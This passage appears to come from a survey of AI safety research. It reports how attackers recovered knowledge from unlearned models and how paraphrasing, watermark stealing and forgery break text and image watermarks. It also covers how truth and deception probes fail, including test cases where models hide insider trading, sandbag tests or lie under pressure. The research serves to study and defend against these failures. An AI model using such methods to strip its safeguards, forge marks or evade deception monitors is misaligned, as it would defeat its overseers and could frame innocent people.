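Here h(x) is the model's internal state at one chosen layer when it reads a text x, and h₀(x) is the original model's state at the same point. The first term pushes the state for a hazardous text x_f towards c·u, a large vector in a random direction that stays fixed throughout training. The second term keeps the state for a harmless text x_r close to h₀(x_r), and α sets the balance between the two terms. The trained model produces gibberish on hazardous topics and behaves normally elsewhere.

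This formula doesn't require the facts to be removed from the weights. A model can make the loss small by learning to recognise a hazardous topic and scramble its internal state in response. There is some evidence that this happens. *Improving the Robustness of Representation Misdirection for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) reports that one word from the hazardous collection can make such models misbehave on an otherwise harmless question, and compares the word to the trigger of a hidden backdoor.

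Li and colleagues did look for hidden knowledge. They trained probes on the unlearned model's internal states, but these did only slightly better than chance. They also ran the automated search that had produced gibberish jailbreaks for ChatGPT in 2023. It extracted the answers from an ordinary model in under 50 steps but got nothing from the unlearned one after 2,500 steps, a run of over seven hours. The search test used only one biology question and one cybersecurity question, and both the search and the probes were tried on the earlier version of the method. The team later reported that fine-tuning could easily undo RMU. They had intended unlearning mainly for models with private weights, whose owners can control fine-tuning.

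### How testers recovered the knowledge

In July 2024, three months after RMU's release, Andy Arditi and Bilal Chughtai published evidence against it. They recovered much of the model's lost accuracy by suppressing a single pattern in its internal states, a method similar to that of the refusal-direction study, on which Arditi was first author.

In August, several members of the original team, including Nathaniel Li, the first author of the benchmark paper, published a flaw themselves. According to Deeb and Roger, the group showed that people could jailbreak RMU with handcrafted attacks, although it had resisted many automated ones. This contradicted Li's original claim that jailbreaks would fail.

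Łucki, Wei and colleagues at ETH Zurich and Princeton made the most thorough attempt that September, in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024). They downloaded the released RMU model and tried several ways of recovering its knowledge. For comparison, they ran the same attacks on a model they had trained merely to refuse questions about the same topics.

| State of the model | RMU, score on hazardous biology | Refusal training, same test |
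|---|---|---|
| No attack | 30% | 28% |
| Brief fine-tuning | 62% | 57% |
| Suppressing patterns in internal states | 65% | 51% |
| Automated search, adapted to unlearning | 54% | 49% |
| Removing a small share of the weights | 54% | 50% |
| Reading answers from intermediate layers | 32% | 48% |

The model had scored 64% before unlearning. RMU was better than refusal training at keeping answers out of the intermediate layers, but each of the other attacks recovered more answers from the RMU model. Fine-tuning worked almost as well with a handful of examples unrelated to the hazardous material. Those examples could not have taught the model the biology, so it must still have had the knowledge after unlearning.

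Łucki and colleagues also explained why the automated search had failed in the RMU paper. RMU adds noise to the model's internal states, which disrupts the standard search so that it finds nothing whether or not the knowledge is there. The search succeeded once the team adapted it to unlearning.

Łucki and colleagues acknowledge that these attacks fall outside RMU's threat model, which gave the attacker only black-box access. That would be a fair defence of a claim about jailbreaks, but not of the claim that the knowledge has gone. A better objection is that the measure was multiple-choice, and choosing the right option from four is easier than explaining how to do something. When the automated attack got the model to answer again, its answers were often wrong and overconfident.

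Deeb and Roger then designed a test of whether unlearning actually removes knowledge. Deeb worked with MATS and Harvard, and Roger did the work at Redwood Research, a nonprofit, before moving to Anthropic. They took a set of unrelated facts, such as the years of historical events, and tried to make a model unlearn all of them. Then they retrained it on four-fifths of the facts and tested it on the remaining fifth. Learning the date of one event doesn't reveal the date of another, so if the model can again answer questions about the held-back facts, it must have kept them.

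Retraining did bring the answers back. For facts that the model had learned in its original training, it recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the untouched model achieved after the same retraining, both for RMU and for the two other methods Deeb and Roger tested. Some of that 88% is luck, since a model that guesses is right a quarter of the time, but guessing alone would score far lower. As a check, they ran the same retraining on invented birthdays that a model had never seen, and it reached only 31% on the birthdays held back from retraining.

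The two other methods did much better at removing birthdays that the researchers had first taught the model by fine-tuning. Recovery was below 35%, little better than guessing. Recently added facts seem easier to remove than facts from the original training, so testing on them can make a method look better than it is.

The test can show that knowledge remains but cannot prove that it is gone, because each fact might be hidden in a different way. It also works only for separate facts, not for skills such as programming. Deeb and Roger recommended that anyone claiming to remove knowledge should first run recovery attacks like theirs, then release the model with the published work so that others can try.

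### Safeguards against retraining

If a few minutes of fine-tuning can undo unlearning, the obvious next step is to make fine-tuning fail. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, proposed a way of doing this in August 2024. Several of them had worked on RMU. Their method, TAR (tampering attack resistance), begins with a model that has already been through unlearning and then rehearses attacks on it. In each round the developers simulate a fine-tuning attack, measure how much the attacker would gain, and adjust the weights to reduce that gain. With θ for the weights, training tries to minimise

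λ · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + L_retain(θ)

where E is the average over the simulated attacks. The first term is small if the model is still ignorant after an attack, the second is small if it remains useful, and λ sets how much the first one counts.

The first version of the paper claimed resistance to 28 attacks of up to 5,000 training steps. A later version gives 26 attacks and hundreds of steps. After these attacks, the protected model scored 35% on average on the hazardous biology questions, compared with 65% for RMU and 71% for a model with no defence. The protection also lowered the model's score on general knowledge from 67% to 55%.

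Tamirisa and colleagues tested their own work far more thoroughly than Eldan and Russinovich had, and added new attacks whenever one broke an early version of TAR. They also reported that TAR did less well against a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small number of parameters, and against some settings unlike those used in its training. They expected that later work could easily fix these problems.

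Four months later, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), a team from Princeton and Google, showed in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that the problems were more serious. Xiangyu Qi was also first author on the 2023 study on removing GPT-3.5's refusals by fine-tuning, and three of the Princeton researchers had just worked with Łucki on RMU.

In their simplest test, Qi and colleagues used TAR's released model and code to repeat three of the original attacks five times each, changing only the random numbers that affect training. In the original paper, two of these attacks had failed and one had partly worked. This time, the best run of each raised the model's score on hazardous biology above 60%. The published results were within the range of the new ones, so nobody had misreported anything, but a real attacker can keep trying until a run succeeds. RepNoise, another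 defence against fine-tuning, failed in the same way.

The retest also found that changing the question format was enough to reveal some of the knowledge an early version of the TAR model had kept. The model scored no better than chance in the benchmark's standard format, but over 45% when the same questions came in its normal chat format. A second version fixed this but, as a side effect, reacted badly to harmless biology questions.

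Tamirisa and colleagues noticed that an older training objective slowed attackers only for the first few steps of fine-tuning, so they chose a different one for their method, TAR. Qi and colleagues suspected that TAR still depended on making the attacker's training unstable at the start. An attack designed to avoid this instability reliably recovered most of the dangerous knowledge. It worked even when the attacker trained the model on harmless biology texts that Tamirisa and colleagues had wanted it to remember, so the model had never lost the dangerous knowledge.

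Qi and colleagues also objected to how Tamirisa's paper counted its attacks. Twenty of the 28 attacks were the same kind of fine-tuning on the same data with different settings. The main result was an average over all 28, although an attacker needs only one that works. The later version of the paper cites the retest and thanks five members of Qi's team for discussions.

### Newer methods and who tests them

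No unlearning method has yet withstood a broad set of recovery attacks by outsiders. NPO, which trains a model away from unwanted answers, looked promising in 2024, when Łucki and colleagues recovered less from it than from RMU, though it damaged the model's general abilities more. A later post on the forum LessWrong, *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, reports that suppressing a pattern in the internal states recovered 64% of what NPO had removed. The same attack produced no confirmed recovery from a newer variant, NPO-ILU, or from gradient difference (GradDiff). But Deeb and Roger had already defeated GradDiff by retraining, so surviving one kind of attack is weak evidence that a method will survive another.

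*Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a different approach, filtering dangerous material out of the training text so that the model never learns it. This avoids hidden remnants, but developers have to do it before training the model. Li and colleagues had also warned that users could put the missing knowledge back by fine-tuning.

Researchers now attack their own methods more often. When Lynch and colleagues reviewed 17 earlier papers in early 2024, only one had tested whether fine-tuning would bring the knowledge back, and none had tried jailbreaks. The RMU paper tried both within months, and the TAR paper made fine-tuning attacks the centre of its evaluation. This has created a new gap, because many developers of tamper-resistant models now test against fine-tuning and little else. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that simple, well-known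 methods can get harmful answers out of such models without fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 conference paper, adds that someone running a model on their own computer can alter its prompts or internal states at much lower cost than retraining it.

The companies that release the largest open-weight models appear to do less testing than the researchers. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no public sign that these companies comprehensively tested what their models could do once someone had removed the safeguards, and noted that Meta generally published no figures for the dangerous capabilities of its Llama models. The paper comes with free software that lets outsiders run such tests without the companies' help.

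## Watermarks for AI-generated text and images

Refusal training and unlearning are meant to stop a model from producing harmful material, whereas a watermark only helps people identify the model's output afterwards, for example when a student hands in a generated essay or someone fills a website with fake reviews. An attacker can remove the mark to pass generated text off as human, or forge it to make an innocent writer look like a cheat or get a company blamed for abusive content its model never produced.

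### The green list

The best-studied text watermark comes from the University of Maryland, where Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described it in January 2023. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Before each choice it gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The watermark changes these scores slightly:

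1. The previous token, usually together with a secret key, sets the starting point of a random-number generator. The same starting point always gives the same numbers.
2. The generator picks a fraction γ of the vocabulary, often half, as the green list.
3. The program adds a small bonus to the score of every green token, and the model then chooses as usual.

The green list changes with every token, so a reader sees no pattern. The bonus steers the model towards green words when several words would fit, but it is too small to matter when only one would, such as "Obama" after "Barack". The watermark is therefore weak in computer code and in passages that the model has memorised.

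The detector needs the key but not the model. It rebuilds the green list at each position and counts how many tokens are on it. If G of T tokens are green, the test score is

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The numerator is the surplus of green tokens over what someone who didn't know the lists would use, and the denominator is the normal random variation. In a passage of 200 tokens with γ = 0.5, a human writer would use about 100 green tokens, give or take 7. If the passage has 140, z is about 5.7. A usual threshold is 4, which human text should pass only about three times in 100,000. If someone rewrites the passage at the same length and 112 green tokens remain, z drops to about 1.7, and roughly one human passage in 22 would score as high.

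In their main test, Kirchenbauer and colleagues detected 98.4% of watermarked passages of this length, with no false alarms. They calculated that an attacker would have to change about a quarter of the tokens in a long text to remove the watermark. When they had a small model replace up to 10% of the tokens, detection barely fell. Replacing 30% lowered detection further but made the text much less fluent.

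They also listed the attacks they knew of, and credited one of the strongest to Goodside, a Twitter user who had posted it that month, before the paper came out, in response to an earlier watermarking proposal. Each green list depends on the text before it, and the attack exploited this by making a systematic change to the finished text, which scrambles the lists.

The threat model left out people who rewrite a text by hand. It also assumed that any other model available to the attacker was much weaker than the watermarked one, since someone with an equally good model would have no reason to use the watermarked one.

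### Paraphrasing and the first dispute

In March 2023, two months after the watermark paper, two groups published attacks that used a weaker model to rewrite a stronger model's text so that it evaded detection.

Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, built DIPPER, a paraphraser that rewrites whole paragraphs. Krishna was a PhD student at the University of Massachusetts and did part of the work at Google. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of human texts, the watermark detector caught every 300-token watermarked passage before paraphrasing and 57% after one heavy rewrite. Watermarking still did better than the other detection methods in the study. The detection rate of DetectGPT, which looks for statistical traces of machine writing, fell from 70% to under 5%.

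The second group came mostly from the same university as the watermark. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues paraphrased the text repeatedly. A later version of their paper, which used DIPPER, reports that detection fell from 99.3% to 9.7%, again on passages of about 300 tokens. They describe the loss of quality as slight. Human raters judged that 70% of the DIPPER paraphrases preserved the content well, but only 61% after the fifth round. That loss would probably matter to a student whose essay has to get the facts right, though it might not matter to a spammer.

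Krishna and colleagues also proposed a defence. The company stores everything its model writes, and the detector searches this database for a passage with the same meaning. In a database of 15 million texts, the search found between 80% and 97% of paraphrases, while wrongly flagging 1% of human texts. Sadasivan and colleagues reduced the search's accuracy to below 60% by paraphrasing the text five times. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) points out that the search may have failed because the paraphrasing had changed the text's meaning.

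The database also makes forgery easy. A teacher could ask the model to paraphrase a student's essay, which would put a near-copy in the database, and then accuse the student of cheating. Sadasivan and colleagues used this method to get human writing flagged as AI-generated every time. Storing every user's conversations is a privacy problem as well.

The two groups also disagreed about theory. Sadasivan and colleagues argued that detection gets harder as models write more like people. They measured a detector by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a random machine text a higher score than a random human one, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. For any detector, they proved,

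AUROC ≤ 1/2 + D − D²/2

where D measures how far apart machine and human writing are. It is 0 if the two are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap. At D = 0.2, no detector can do better than 0.68. Krishna and colleagues replied that the proof doesn't apply to their defence, because looking up a stored text doesn't depend on how human it sounds. It doesn't rule out watermarks either. As Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge, a watermark makes machine text differ from human text on purpose, which can keep D close to 1 until someone paraphrases the text.

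The Maryland watermark team answered its critics in June with *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023). The team argued that rewriting dilutes a watermark but seldom removes it, because people and models reuse phrases from the original. Detection therefore depends on the amount of text tested. In the example above, 56% of the tokens were still green after rewriting. If a longer text kept that proportion, z would reach 4 at about 1,100 tokens. When the team asked volunteers to rewrite texts to remove the watermark, the detector could usually still find it after about 800 tokens, or roughly 600 words, with a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000.

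These results are compatible with the attacks. Sadasivan and colleagues tested short passages that a machine rewrote several times, while the Maryland team tested longer ones that people or machines rewrote once. Together, the results suggest that watermark detection is much more likely to work on a long essay than on a short fake review.

### An impossibility theorem

These attacks defeated particular schemes, so a better design might have resisted them. In November 2023, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues from Harvard, George Mason University and Sapienza University of Rome published *Watermarks in the Sand*, which tried to settle whether any design could resist attack. Its proof concerns strong watermarks, defined as those that no attacker with realistic computing power can erase without noticeably reducing the output's quality.

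They proved that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions:

- The attacker can judge whether a changed answer is still as good a response to the prompt as the original.
- The attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and a manageable number of such changes can lead from one good answer to any other.

The attacker makes random changes to the text one at a time and keeps only those that don't lower its quality. After enough steps, the text has changed so much that it no longer depends on the secret key. The detector then flags it only as often as it flags text unrelated to the model. This false-alarm rate must be low for the detector to be useful, so the watermark is almost certainly gone. The attacker doesn't need to know the key, or even which watermark the company uses.

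The first assumption is easy to accept, because checking an answer is usually no harder than writing one, and an attacker can ask the watermarked model itself to do the checking. The second is more doubtful. It fails for a prompt with a single right answer, although such a prompt also leaves no alternative wordings in which to hide a watermark. For ordinary prompts, nobody can verify directly that small changes connect all the good answers, or how many changes an attacker would need to make.

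Zhang and colleagues therefore tried the attack on real schemes. On text from a version of Llama 2 with the Maryland watermark, the average z-score fell from 6.2 to 1.6. GPT-4 compared the texts before and after the attack and only slightly preferred the originals. The attack also removed two other text watermarks and two image watermarks.

A more practical objection, which Sadasivan and colleagues raised, is that the attack only has to preserve a text's quality and can change its meaning. Zhang and colleagues intended this, because a cheating student only needs an essay that would get the same grade. Someone who wants to hide the origin of a particular claim has to preserve its meaning too, which is harder, and the theorem doesn't cover that case.

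### Stealing the rules

Forgery received less attention than removal at first. Sadasivan and colleagues had shown that it was possible by querying a watermarked model a million times to estimate the green lists that follow 181 common words. They attacked the simplest version of the Maryland watermark, in which each list depends only on the previous token. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had warned in their original paper that an observer could work out this version's rules by counting.

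Basing each list on several previous tokens makes the rules harder to work out, but it also makes the watermark easier to remove, because changing one token disturbs several lists. Researchers therefore thought that designers had to trade one kind of protection against the other. The follow-up paper from Maryland recommended a variant called SelfHash, which seemed to provide both kinds of protection well.

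*Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (Jovanović, Staab and Vechev, February 2024), a paper from ETH Zurich, showed that attackers could both forge and remove a watermark that makes a model favour certain "green" words. The researchers' program compared a watermarked model's answers with ordinary text to estimate which words were likely to be green. An attacker can then favour those words to forge the watermark or avoid them to remove it. Each attack succeeded more than 80% of the time on average, and the queries cost less than $50 at the prices OpenAI then charged for ChatGPT.

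The Maryland team had thought long texts fairly safe, and a standard paraphraser almost never removed the SelfHash mark from them. With the stolen rules, the paraphraser succeeded over 80% of the time, while no other method that Jovanović and colleagues tried reached 25%. Their attacker knew the design but had neither the key nor access to a detector, so everything that Kerckhoffs' principle allows a defender to keep secret stayed secret.

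Later papers study forgery in its own right. *DITTO* (2025) describes how to forge a watermark by training another model on a watermarked model's output. *Beyond A Fixed Seal* (2026) describes an attack that adapts as it infers the watermark's rules from 10,000 watermarked texts. In several of the paper's tests of watermark removal, detectors did no better than chance.

### Images

A watermark seems easier to hide in an image than in text. Goedecke (2026) explains in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove* that digital images contain a lot of noise that people can't see, while almost any change to a sentence is noticeable. The same noise also lets an attacker alter an image without anyone noticing.

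The "Erasing the Invisible" contest at NeurIPS 2024, a leading machine-learning conference, tested how well image watermarks survive attacks by many people at once. Such contests are also a way to pay people to look for flaws. This one had two tracks of 300 images each. According to *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (2025), contestants in one track knew the watermarking method but not its settings, and those in the other knew nothing about it. The organisers scored entries on how many watermarks the detector still found, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and on how good the images still looked.

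*Watermark Overwriting Attack on StegaStamp algorithm* (2025) reports that one team in the contest removed the watermarks from all 150 of its test images with little loss of quality, yet placed only fifth among 65 participants. StegaStamp is a 2020 method for hiding links in physical photographs. Contestants could submit entries to the leaderboard up to five times a day and see their results, an advantage that a real attacker may lack.

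### SynthID and Claude's watermark

The most widely known commercial watermark is SynthID, which Google DeepMind developed for images, video, audio and text. Rijo (2026) writes in *Explaining SynthID* that a detector should still find the mark after someone crops, compresses, filters or screenshots the file. Bonk (2026) reported in *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content* that in August 2026 Google let users remove the visible marks from its AI-generated content but kept the invisible ones. This makes SynthID more important for images without a visible mark.

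That April a software developer with the username Aloshdenny had claimed to have reverse-engineered SynthID for images. The developer said it was possible to strip the mark from generated images and to insert it into other pictures. Google said this was untrue. Weatherbed (2026), in *Has Google's AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?*, concluded "Kind of, but not really." The claim about insertion is the more serious, because inserting the mark would let someone pass off a genuine photograph as a fake.

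Academics have made the stronger claim that their attack completely breaks the text version, SynthID-Text. SynthID-Text runs a tournament among possible next words. In each round, or layer, a random function based on the secret key picks the winners, and the detector later looks for words that tend to win. In *Google's LLM Watermarking System is Vulnerable to Layer Inflation Attack*, Omidi, Dong and Wang studied a detector that averages the scores from all the layers. They proved that this average is vulnerable when the number of layers increases, and built a black-box attack that exploits the weakness.

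Such results have mattered more since 2 August 2026, when the European Union began requiring AI providers serving its market to mark AI-generated content. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the company is using a version of SynthID-Text for new Claude models worldwide. When the choice between words is close, this type of watermark settles it with a number that depends on the key and the preceding words, instead of a random number. It doesn't give any word a fixed bonus.

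Anthropic expects its text watermark to survive light editing but accepts that a complete rewrite will remove it. The company also says the watermark can't show whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) pointed out that a press office could add the watermark to a press release drafted by people just by having Claude tidy it up.

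Anthropic said that its watermark had no practical effect on the quality or content of Claude's answers, citing tests of content, creativity and readability. Research reported a month later has cast doubt on that claim. *AI watermarking could make LLM guardrail adherence unpredictable* (Hale, 2026) described findings suggesting that watermarks can make a model less secure. *AI filigranı ters tepti* (CHIP Online, 2026), a Turkish report on the same research, named SynthID-Text and said that it could also change which software tools a model chooses. This would be a side effect rather than a failure to mark text, and readability tests would probably not detect it.

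### What a weak watermark can do

Goedecke thinks text watermarks will always be trivial to remove. Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, agrees that rewriting the text with another model would remove Claude's watermark, but adds that this could make the text worse, because the attacker doesn't know which words carry the watermark and has to change many of them.

Defenders of watermarks can accept all this. Zhang and colleagues, who proved the impossibility theorem, wrote that weak watermarks "will not foil a determined attacker" but can still be useful. A weak watermark has to survive only a specified set of changes, or just copying and pasting. It can help developers keep AI-generated text out of training data, and it makes cheating and misinformation less convenient. Many people who paste a chatbot's answer into an essay will not paraphrase it five times to avoid detection.

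The argument that a watermark is meant only to catch careless users is a good answer to removal attacks, provided that companies claim no more than this, but a poor answer to forgery. A careless cheat who escapes detection does limited harm, while a determined forger can harm someone who has never used the model. Forgery also becomes more useful as people place more trust in positive results. Such a watermark therefore still needs protection against skilled forgers.

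Companies also have to decide who may use the detector. Stellman (2026), in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, noted in November that most people had no way to test for Claude's mark. Anthropic has promised a detection service, and Goedecke expects the EU rules eventually to make such checks free for everyone in the EU. Free checks would help teachers and editors, but also attackers. When Sadasivan and colleagues assumed that an attacker could check each paraphrase against the detector and keep the best, detection in one test fell from 99.8% to 4%.

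### Why academics found so many of the flaws

Academics found and explained most of the flaws in text watermarks, whereas users found the first flaws in refusal training and academics explained them. The simplest reason is that the public had little to attack. In February 2024, Jovanović and colleagues knew of no company that had deployed a text watermark. Academics could still study one because the Maryland team had published its method and code. They could add the watermark to an open-weight model, choose their own key and run the detector as often as they liked. Hobbyists tend to attack products. Aloshdenny's claim, for example, concerned a watermark that Google was already using.

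Hobbyists also get less reward from removing a watermark than from jailbreaking a model. A jailbreak produces a forbidden answer that anyone can see in a screenshot, but a text without its watermark looks like any other text, and only someone with a detector can tell that the attack worked.

The claims made for watermarks also suited academics. A watermark comes with a stated false-alarm rate and a formula for how much text the detector needs, so a critic can attack it with a proof as well as an experiment. A proof can also cover designs that nobody has built yet. Zhang's team included cryptographers, whose field has for decades relied on defining what an attacker can do and proving what follows.

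Finding these flaws took little money. Jovanović's attack cost less than $50 in queries, and the early paraphrasing attacks ran on models that anyone could download. The people who found the flaws had training in statistics or security, and time to use it on a technique that few people outside research had reason to care about. OpenAI was already working on a text watermark with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in 2022, so its staff may have found some of the same flaws earlier without publishing them.

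Academics may find the next flaws harder to confirm. They can still study SynthID-Text, because Google has published the method. But Claude uses its own version of it with a secret key, and until Anthropic opens its detector to outsiders, they can't tell whether an attack that works on the published method also works on Claude.

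## Probes that read a model's internal state

A probe looks for a pattern in a model's internal states that correlates with falsehood, deception or a harmful request. Developers don't add this pattern deliberately, as they do a watermark. If training reliably produces such patterns, developers could use them to check a model's statements without trusting the model.

Critics of probes mostly found flaws by testing a probe on new kinds of examples, and rarely had to attack it. The tests showed that the probe was detecting something other than what it was meant to detect.

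### What a probe detects

As a language model processes a token, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, the activations h. A linear probe converts them into a probability:

p = σ(w·h + b)

The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, sums the results (w·h) and adds a constant b. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) then turns the total into a number p between 0 and 1. To train a probe for truth, researchers run the model on statements they have labelled true or false, and adjust w and b until p is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones.

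A probe's high accuracy shows that something in the activations separates true statements from false ones, but it may not be truth. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) compare the problem to training an image classifier on cows in grass and camels in sand, where the classifier may learn to recognise grass instead of cows. Researchers can only label statements whose truth is settled, and nearly all the true ones are also commonly believed and easy to look up. A probe for "commonly believed" would therefore score about as well as a probe for truth, but would fail on the questions where people most need help.

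Levinstein and Herrmann tested this on a method by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, who claimed in their paper's title that a model's internal state "knows when it's lying". They rebuilt the probes for Meta's LLaMA 30b. Probes trained on other topics were 81–83% accurate on scientific facts. When the facts were negated, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 37–41%, worse than chance. Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53–60%.

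### Contrast-consistent search

A method that needs no labels would avoid part of this problem. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, December 2022) proposed one called contrast-consistent search (CCS). The team came from Berkeley and Peking University and included Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote *Jailbroken* the following year. In a companion post for alignment researchers, Burns explained that the larger hope was to recover beliefs that nobody could label as true or false, from models that know more than people do.

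CCS works in three steps:

1. Take a yes-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and write it out once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No".
2. Run the model on both versions and record the activations. Subtract the average "Yes" activations from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect which word came last.
3. Train a probe to give the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that make the following loss as small as possible, on average.

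L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to about 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second is small when at least one of them is close to 0. Without the second term, the probe could answer 0.5 every time and get a loss of 0. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while two answers of 0.5 give 0.25. Nothing in the formula refers to truth, so Burns and colleagues were assuming that truth has this consistent structure and that few other features of a model do.

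On ten sets of questions, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. The most promising result came from a test with prompts that began with wrongly answered questions. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS still identified the right answer from its activations 83.8% of the time. Most of the other models weren't misled by the prompts, so the evidence that CCS can find the right answer when a model's output is false rests largely on one model. Burns and colleagues called their work an initial step and a proof of concept.

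Levinstein and Herrmann published their critique in June 2023, less than seven months later. They ran CCS on LLaMA 30b using simple sentences and their negations. The loss was close to zero, as it should be, but accuracy was only 50–57%. The lowest possible score is 50%, because CCS doesn't determine which of its two answers means "true" and researchers count whichever labelling does better. In two of the three layers they tested, the probe had mainly learned to detect the word "not", which the subtraction in step 2 should have prevented.

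That experiment isn't decisive. The original tests used longer texts, such as film reviews, and CCS had managed only about 62% on GPT-J, the one model in them with the same general design as LLaMA. Levinstein and Herrmann also accepted that a better version of step 2 might exist. Their logical argument is harder to escape. For a statement x and any property P, such as being commonly believed,

Pr(x and P) + Pr(not x, or not P) = 1

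"True and commonly believed" is therefore just as consistent as "true", and a probe for it would satisfy CCS equally well.

That December, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, turned the argument into a theorem about CCS itself. The team worked at Google DeepMind and Google Research. Take any yes-no feature of a question, for example whether it has an even number of letters, and let f be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. A probe that gives p⁺ = f and p⁻ = 1 − f has a loss of

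[f − (1 − (1 − f))]² + min(f, 1 − f)² = 0

No probe can do better, and this one has nothing to do with truth. The theorem shows that such probes can exist, but not that training will produce them, so the team also ran experiments. In one, they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. CCS had been good at telling positive reviews from negative ones, but its accuracy fell to 50%. In many training runs, it instead perfectly distinguished prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed". Both versions of each question contained the same word, so the probe must have used the way the word combined with the answer, not just the word itself.

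Farquhar and colleagues then brought the prompts closer to real use by adding a line that gave the opinion of a character called Alice. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the one expressed in the review. When the prompt described only Alice's general attitude to companies, almost half the training runs still produced a probe that predicted her opinion on questions about companies. This is a serious problem for a lie detector, because a model often has to represent what somebody else thinks.

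Two standard statistical methods made the same mistakes, including one that finds the direction in which the activations vary most. As Farquhar and colleagues note, Scott Emmons had already pointed out that this method was 97–98% as effective as CCS in the original paper's experiments. Burns and colleagues had treated a similar observation as good news because it suggested that truth is easy to find inside a model. Their critics concluded instead that CCS finds whatever is most prominent, and that truth had happened to be prominent in the original datasets.

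Later researchers tried to rescue parts of the idea. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes a different normalisation because the most prominent feature left after step 2 may not be knowledge. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) reports more encouraging evidence. Its probes carried over from easy questions to hard ones and from truthful answers to untruthful ones.

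### Apollo's deception probes

In February 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and three colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, moved from detecting falsehood to detecting the intention to deceive. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The researchers told a model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then made it begin the same factual statement in both cases, such as "The blue whale is the...". The probe had to identify which instruction the model had received from its activations. The researchers left out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe couldn't simply rely on whether the statement was true.

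The probe then did well on quite different tasks, including one where a model hides insider trading and one where it deliberately does badly on a test. Its AUROC was over 0.96, compared with 0.5 for guessing. With a threshold meant to flag only 1% of ordinary answers, it reportedly caught at least 96% of deceptive ones.

Goldowsky-Dill and his co-authors warned that the choice of threshold was unstable, and that a change as small as reading a different layer could greatly alter how much deception the probe caught. Sixteen months later, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) reported in *Did you lie?* that the released code did not match the published method. The method gives each answer the average score of its tokens and sets the threshold using those averages, but the code set it using the scores of individual tokens. Correcting this reduced the share of deceptive answers caught in a role-playing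 test from 96% to 73.2%. It did not change the AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold. Cooney and colleagues were government testers at the UK AI Security Institute, but they needed no special access to find the mismatch because Apollo had released its code.

The probe did worse on other kinds of deception. Natarajan and colleagues, from the training programme LASR Labs and the same government institute, tried Apollo's recipe on ten datasets. The AUROC averaged 0.69. It was highest, at 0.98, on a task that explicitly told the model to lie, and lowest, at 0.37, on lies told under pressure. At 0.37, the probe usually rated honest answers as more deceptive than lies. When they trained a probe on prompts about lying under pressure, it reached 0.70 on that dataset. They recommend that organisations decide which kind of deception worries them most and train a probe for it. Most of their tests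 used a fairly small model, Gemma 2 9B. This may explain part of the drop, since Cooney and colleagues found that detectors tend to work better on more capable models.

The broadest benchmark of the period, Liars' Bench (Kretschmar and colleagues, November 2025), includes models that researchers told to lie and models they trained to lie. According to Cooney and colleagues, Apollo's kind of probe performed close to chance in many of the benchmark's settings.

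### Doubts about the examples

These tests assume that someone can tell which of a model's answers are lies. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda doubt this in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025). All three worked at Google DeepMind, but Bilal Chughtai had co-written Apollo's paper nine months earlier, and in 2024 had helped show that the unlearning method RMU left knowledge in the model.

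They describe three ways a label can be wrong. The behaviour may be a reflex, as when researchers train a model to give wrong answers to users with a certain name. It may also be role-play. In one test from the honesty benchmark MASK, the model plays a secret service agent who hides a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions, including "I snap to attention", which suggests it was writing fiction. Finally, the prompt may change what the model takes to be true. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. In the MASK scenarios, by contrast, it nearly always went back to being Gemini as soon as they told it to stop role-playing.

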